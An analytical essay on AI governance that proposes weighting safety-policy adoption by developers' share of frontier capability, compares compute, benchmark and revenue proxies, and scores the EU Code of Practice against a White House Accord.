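The evidence suggests that one developer's stricter rules lead others to tighten theirs when the measures cost little or a law requires them. Publishing a framework, reporting incidents and testing models before release have all spread among the leading Western developers, and some of these practices later became law. For these measures, a growing count of adopters can come before a fall in risk, because early adopters show others what is possible and give legislators a text to copy.

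All four of the leading companies that once promised to stop have weakened or dropped those promises. A count of companies with safety frameworks does not reflect this change, because each company still has one. The 2026 delays at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company may still choose to pause, but a choice made after an incident protects less reliably than a rule that applies before one.

The most valuable safeguards are probably the most conditional on what rivals do, so counting the policies that include them overstates progress as long as any capable developer stays careless. Conditional promises also make it more valuable to persuade that developer. If the one careless competitor near the frontier adopted strong safeguards and could prove it, Anthropic's promise to match its rivals, and to delay if necessary, would also take effect.

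## Weighting adoption by share of frontier capability

Two measures can track catastrophic risk more closely than an adoption count. Capability-weighted coverage is the share of frontier capability held by developers that a policy binds, reduced if the policy is weak. The weakest-developer check measures how strictly the policy binds the least-bound developer above the danger threshold, regardless of that developer's share. Each can mislead in cases where the other doesn't, and coverage depends heavily on how one measures capability.

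### Five developers and sixty countries

To calculate coverage, give each developer three numbers. Its share of frontier capability is c. The value b is 1 if the policy binds the developer and 0 if it doesn't. Strictness, s, runs from 0 for a rule that changes nothing to 1 for a rule that removes as much of the danger as any rule could. Then multiply the three numbers for each developer and add up the results:

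Coverage = c₁b₁s₁ + c₂b₂s₂ + … + cₙbₙsₙ

The check passes if the lowest value of b × s among developers above the danger threshold reaches a minimum chosen in advance.

Suppose developers A to E hold 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of frontier capability, and a fully strict policy binds A to D. The adoption rate is 80% and coverage is 95%. If only A, B and C are above the danger threshold, the policy binds every developer able to cause the catastrophe. Then training becomes cheaper, and D and E cross the threshold. The adoption rate and coverage stay the same, but E can now cause the catastrophe and is not bound. Next, sixty countries with no frontier developer adopt the policy, which raises the count by sixty but leaves coverage unchanged.

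| Situation | Adopters | Coverage | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy binds A–D, and A–C are above the threshold | 4 | 95% | 1 |
| D and E cross the threshold | 4 | 95% | 0 |
| Sixty countries without a frontier developer adopt | 64 | 95% | 0 |
| E then adopts a weak version (strictness 0.2) | 65 | 96% | 0.2 |
| E adopts the full policy instead | 65 | 100% | 1 |

If A had refused and the other four had adopted, the adoption rate would again have been 80%, but coverage would have been only 65%.

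Once all five developers are above the threshold, the check stays at 0 as long as E has not adopted the policy, whether or not the policy binds anyone else. A government that relied on the check alone would see no benefit in regulating A, which holds more than a third of all capability, even though that benefit could be large if the developers' hazards are mostly independent.

Coverage equals the proportional fall in total risk only if each developer's risk is proportional to its capability and a rule of strictness s removes a fraction s of that risk. Even then, adding up independent risks introduces a small error. Case 2, the earlier example with one very dangerous developer among ten, breaks the first assumption. If all ten had equal capability, a rule that cut the other nine developers' risk by 90% would have coverage of 81%, but total risk would fall by only 15%, because coverage doesn't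 account for differences in carelessness.

### What to use as the share

Frontier capability has no agreed unit, so anyone who calculates coverage must choose a measurable proxy. The main candidates are chips owned, computing power used, training compute, benchmark scores and number of users.

Estimates of chip ownership are the most complete. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about a quarter and all Chinese companies combined at just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the servers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

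But the companies that own AI chips are often not the developers that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. A rule that bound only OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore score close to zero, while one that bound only Oracle, which mainly rents its AI chips to others, would score several per cent.

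The computing power a lab uses is closer to what matters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of it five American labs used for research, training and serving customers. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The last column below divides each lab's median estimate by the sum of the five.

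| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, so DeepMind used less than a third of its parent company's chips.

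Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that these five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. It estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, and the five labs' 6.1 million would be 38% of that. Much of the rest is probably used to recommend videos and advertisements, serve smaller developers or run open-weights models. Using the world total as the denominator would be a mistake when weighting adoption for catastrophic risk, because even a perfect rule covering all five labs would score at most 38%.

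The five-lab total errs in the other direction because it leaves out China. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the largest American developers so far, which it attributes more to the progress of the research than to its priorities. As a rough correction, Chinese companies own about a million H100-equivalents, and if Chinese developers used every one, they would account for 14% of a total that included them.

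Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, before training begins, whereas test results come only after development and user numbers only after launch. But training compute predicts capability poorly. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi, released about six months later, still scored slightly higher on the general capability index (148.2 against 147.4). Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and it has no figures for many recent closed models.

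Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but they don't divide naturally into shares. Seven models released by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai between February and April 2026 scored between 149.9 and 159.4. If each developer's share is its score divided by the total, all seven have nearly the same share and the three Chinese companies hold 42% of capability. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary, and counting only the points above the score of Anthropic's best model of August 2025 reduces the Chinese share to 27%. Adding up scores also gives more weight to a country with many similar developers than to a country with one, even if the total effort is the same.

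The number of users matters for harms that spread through everyday use, but data on it are poor. Revenue is a rough substitute. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That comparison misses people who download an open-weights model and run it themselves.

| Stand-in for capability | OpenAI and Anthropic together | Chinese developers |
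|---|---|---|
| AI chips owned worldwide | Close to 0% | Just over 5% |
| Computing power used by five US labs, plus all Chinese-owned chips | 41% | 14% |
| Training compute of seven developers' models | 16% | 5% |
| Benchmark scores of seven developers | 29% | 42% |
| Benchmark points above an August 2025 model | 40% | 27% |
| AI revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and six Chinese firms | 91% | 9% |

The rows cover different sets of companies, so small differences between them mean nothing. The training row, for instance, has no figures for Google or Meta, and Grok 4 makes up 80% of it. Still, a range of 5% to 42% for Chinese developers is wide enough to change the assessment of any agreement that leaves China out. Computing power used is probably the least bad measure of how well an agreement covers the leading labs, because it includes work on unreleased models and a company can't inflate it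 by training on test questions. Benchmarks are more useful for deciding which developers are above the danger threshold.

### Two instruments scored

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and the White House Accord make a useful comparison because many of the same companies signed both. To score strictness, the calculation below asks four questions, each worth 0.25:

- Can an outsider check whether the company complies?
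- Is there a penalty for a breach?
- Does the rule reach models that the company uses only internally?
- Does the rule set the acceptable level of risk, so that the company doesn't choose its own?

The EU chapter scores 0.5 because the AI Office has inspection powers and the law behind the Code provides for fines. It earns no points for its coverage of unreleased models, which is only partial, and it lets signatories set their own limits for acceptable risk.

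The Accord earns 0.25 for covering training. It gets half marks (0.125) for outside checks, because the companies choose the auditors, who have not yet examined anything. Its total is 0.375. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page, deliberately light-touch text that refers only vaguely to possible future "laws or regulations". Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

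| Measure | EU Code, safety chapter | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 22 | 6 |
| Coverage before strictness, five US labs' computing power | 84% | 100% |
| The same, plus all Chinese-owned chips | 72% | 86% |
| Coverage before strictness, chips owned worldwide | About 55–65% | About 38% |
| Strictness | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Coverage with strictness, five US labs | 42% | 38% |
| Check, if only the five US labs are above the threshold | 0 | 0.375 |
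| Check, if a Chinese developer is above it too | 0 | 0 |

The Code is well ahead by count. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories besides xAI, but 15 of these 22 companies are not among the twelve developers compared earlier. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories in August 2025, four more than the list shows. Whatever the reason, the difference doesn't affect coverage, because four of the five labs are on the list and Meta had already refused.

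Before adjusting for strictness, the Accord has higher coverage than the Code because Meta signed the Accord. Nvidia's signature raises the Accord's count but not its coverage, since Nvidia isn't one of the five labs. If coverage is measured by share of chips owned, the Code ranks first, because Microsoft and Amazon own many chips and signed the Code but not the Accord. The range for the Code is wide because Oracle's exact share is uncertain. An advocate of either instrument could therefore choose a reasonable denominator that ranks it first.

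Once strictness is included, the Code and the Accord are almost level, and the four-point gap between them is smaller than the uncertainty in the data. Varying Meta's computing power across its 90% range, with the other labs' held at their medians, could move the Code's 84% to anywhere from 76% to 89%. The scoring matters even more, since giving the Accord's auditors full marks would raise its coverage to 50% and giving them none would lower it to 25%.

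The check gives the Code a 0 because Meta has not signed it. That is a little too low, since the EU's AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs. If the Act were scored instead of the Code, all five labs would score 0.5. No Chinese developer has signed either instrument, so if one published an open-weights model above the danger threshold for cyberattacks, neither instrument would restrain that developer, and both checks would correctly give a 0.

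### Choosing a measure

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a law's threshold should match its purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups could exempt firms with few employees, while a law against misuse could single out models that do well in tests of dangerous skills. Similarly, the right measure of adoption depends on how the harm would happen.

If the harm would start inside the most capable labs, such as a loss of control over a model that a company uses for its own research, coverage is the better measure. Each lab adds its own risk, so a rule that binds four of the five still reduces the total. The most suitable denominator would be computing power used for research and training, excluding what serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, but comparable estimates are not available for all labs. If one lab is known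 to be far more careless than the rest, coverage needs an explicit estimate of each lab's risk, or at least a warning next to the figure.

Misuse is different because an attacker who is free to choose will go to the least-constrained developer above the threshold. The check is therefore the right measure, since 95% coverage is not enough if the remaining 5% includes a model that can do the damage. The check needs a separate list of developers for each danger because the threshold varies.

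For harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice from chatbots, the share of users is more informative than either. If one company has a billion users and another has a thousand, a rule for the first protects far more people, however capable the second company's model is. Some European laws already take the number of users into account. The Digital Services Act puts stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lets regulators treat a model's reach, for instance 10,000 registered business users, as a sign of systemic risk.

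Some rules, such as export controls on chips, act on developers through their suppliers. Their effect depends on which suppliers take part. A step in the supply chain is closed only if every supplier at that step takes part, but closing one essential step may be enough to stop a newcomer. Each step's strictness score is therefore that of its least strict supplier, and the chain's score is that of its strictest step.

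Of the chip suppliers named earlier, SK Hynix and Samsung could both be bound by an agreement and Micron would still be free to sell memory. An agreement that bound only TSMC would have fewer members, but an outsider could buy hardly any advanced processors.

For local harms, a plain count of countries is good enough. A law against sexual images made without consent mainly protects the people who live under it, even if a neighbouring country has no such law. Sixty more countries adopting one would be real progress. Weighting the count by population would improve it modestly, but weighting it by frontier capability would make no sense.

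Many policies address several harms at once and need more than one measure. California's SB 53, for example, covers both internal use and released models, so assessing it requires both coverage and the check. When evidence is scarce, training compute can be an easy first filter for choosing which developers to test, which is roughly the role Bommasani and colleagues give it. They also warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. An earlier AI rule in New York did that, and few companies complied. The same caution applies to the check, because a company's own statement that its model is below the danger threshold is weak evidence.

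### Hidden models, moving shares and contested scores

Unreleased models are a problem for both measures. When Anthropic suspended access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026, its share, if based on public benchmark scores, would have fallen overnight, although the company still had the models. A share based on computing power avoids that error but doesn't show whether an internal model has crossed a danger threshold. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that, under the unpublished federal framework, a company's own employees would have limited access to a model while officials reviewed it. The government could learn from such a review which developers belong in the check, though the public would probably not find out.

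Shares also change quickly. In the spring of 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If everything else stayed at its December 2025 level, the contract would raise Anthropic's share of the five labs' computing power from 19% to 24% and cut xAI's from 10% to 5%. Epoch AI found in November that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If computing power followed spending, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in the spring of 2027.

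These shifts change coverage only when capability moves between developers that a policy binds and developers that it doesn't, so they matter less than one might expect. Both companies in the rental deal had signed the Code and the Accord, so the deal would not have changed either instrument's coverage before adjusting for strictness. Still, anyone who publishes a coverage figure should date it and recalculate it at least every few months. Accounting choices can also change the figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the treatment of models that cloud companies run on a developer's behalf could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by roughly 10–25%.

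Strictness is the weakest part of the calculation, because the same companies look lax by one standard and fairly reliable by another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept an earlier set of pledges. The top six, which included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, each scored at least 66%.

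The two results are compatible. Stelling and colleagues compared companies' written commitments with the practices of industries that have decades of experience. The other study measured whether companies had kept their promises, some of which may have been easy to keep. Stelling and colleagues' standard is more demanding and more relevant to catastrophic risk, but it has a serious limit. They scored whether a commitment appeared in the document, so a company could score well without following its own framework.

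Even so, a rough score is better than none, because leaving strictness out gives every rule a 1. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments, of which eight, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the framework they promised. All five of the American labs had, so coverage is 100% before accounting for strictness. If Anthropic has a strictness of 0.34 and the other four have the median of 0.18, coverage falls to about 21%. It could not exceed 34% on these scores, since no company scored higher than Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so a critic can change the ones that seem wrong and recalculate.

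Critics may also object that weighting rewards large firms for accepting weak rules. Five signatures gave the Accord full coverage before adjusting for strictness, and the signatories' own industry supplied the draft. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive called the agreement only "a start" (both quoted by Basu). A coverage figure that ignored strictness would support Sacks's view. Printing coverage and strictness side by side would keep readers from mistaking full participation by the labs for full protection.

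Large firms sometimes deserve more weight, though. Seven companies made the earlier White House pledges in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The count more than doubled, but the six companies that scored best on keeping their pledges were all among the first seven, and each of the nine that joined later scored 60% or less. Giving the leading labs more weight would have produced a higher and more accurate figure for the part of the industry that matters most to catastrophic risk.

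Governments may neglect small developers if their adoption hardly changes the weighted figure. Fortune found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models under the federal framework. A developer with 2% of computing power today may cross the danger threshold in two years, and persuading it to accept a rule will probably be easier before it has a valuable model to protect. The check would count that developer only after it had crossed. One answer is to run the check twice, once for developers above the threshold now and once for those likely to cross it within a year or two.

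The objection that small states lose their voice is harder to answer. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, uses Epoch AI's data to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. A measure weighted this way gives most countries a score of almost zero, although their people would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone. Diplomats who used coverage to decide whom to invite would invite two governments.

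But a measure of how much danger a policy removes does not have to determine who gets a vote. The countries at New Delhi could insist on an equal say in the rules and still admit that their signatures constrain no frontier developer. Some of them also have more influence than their share of frontier capability suggests. The Netherlands, for example, has no lab among the five, but it has authority over ASML.
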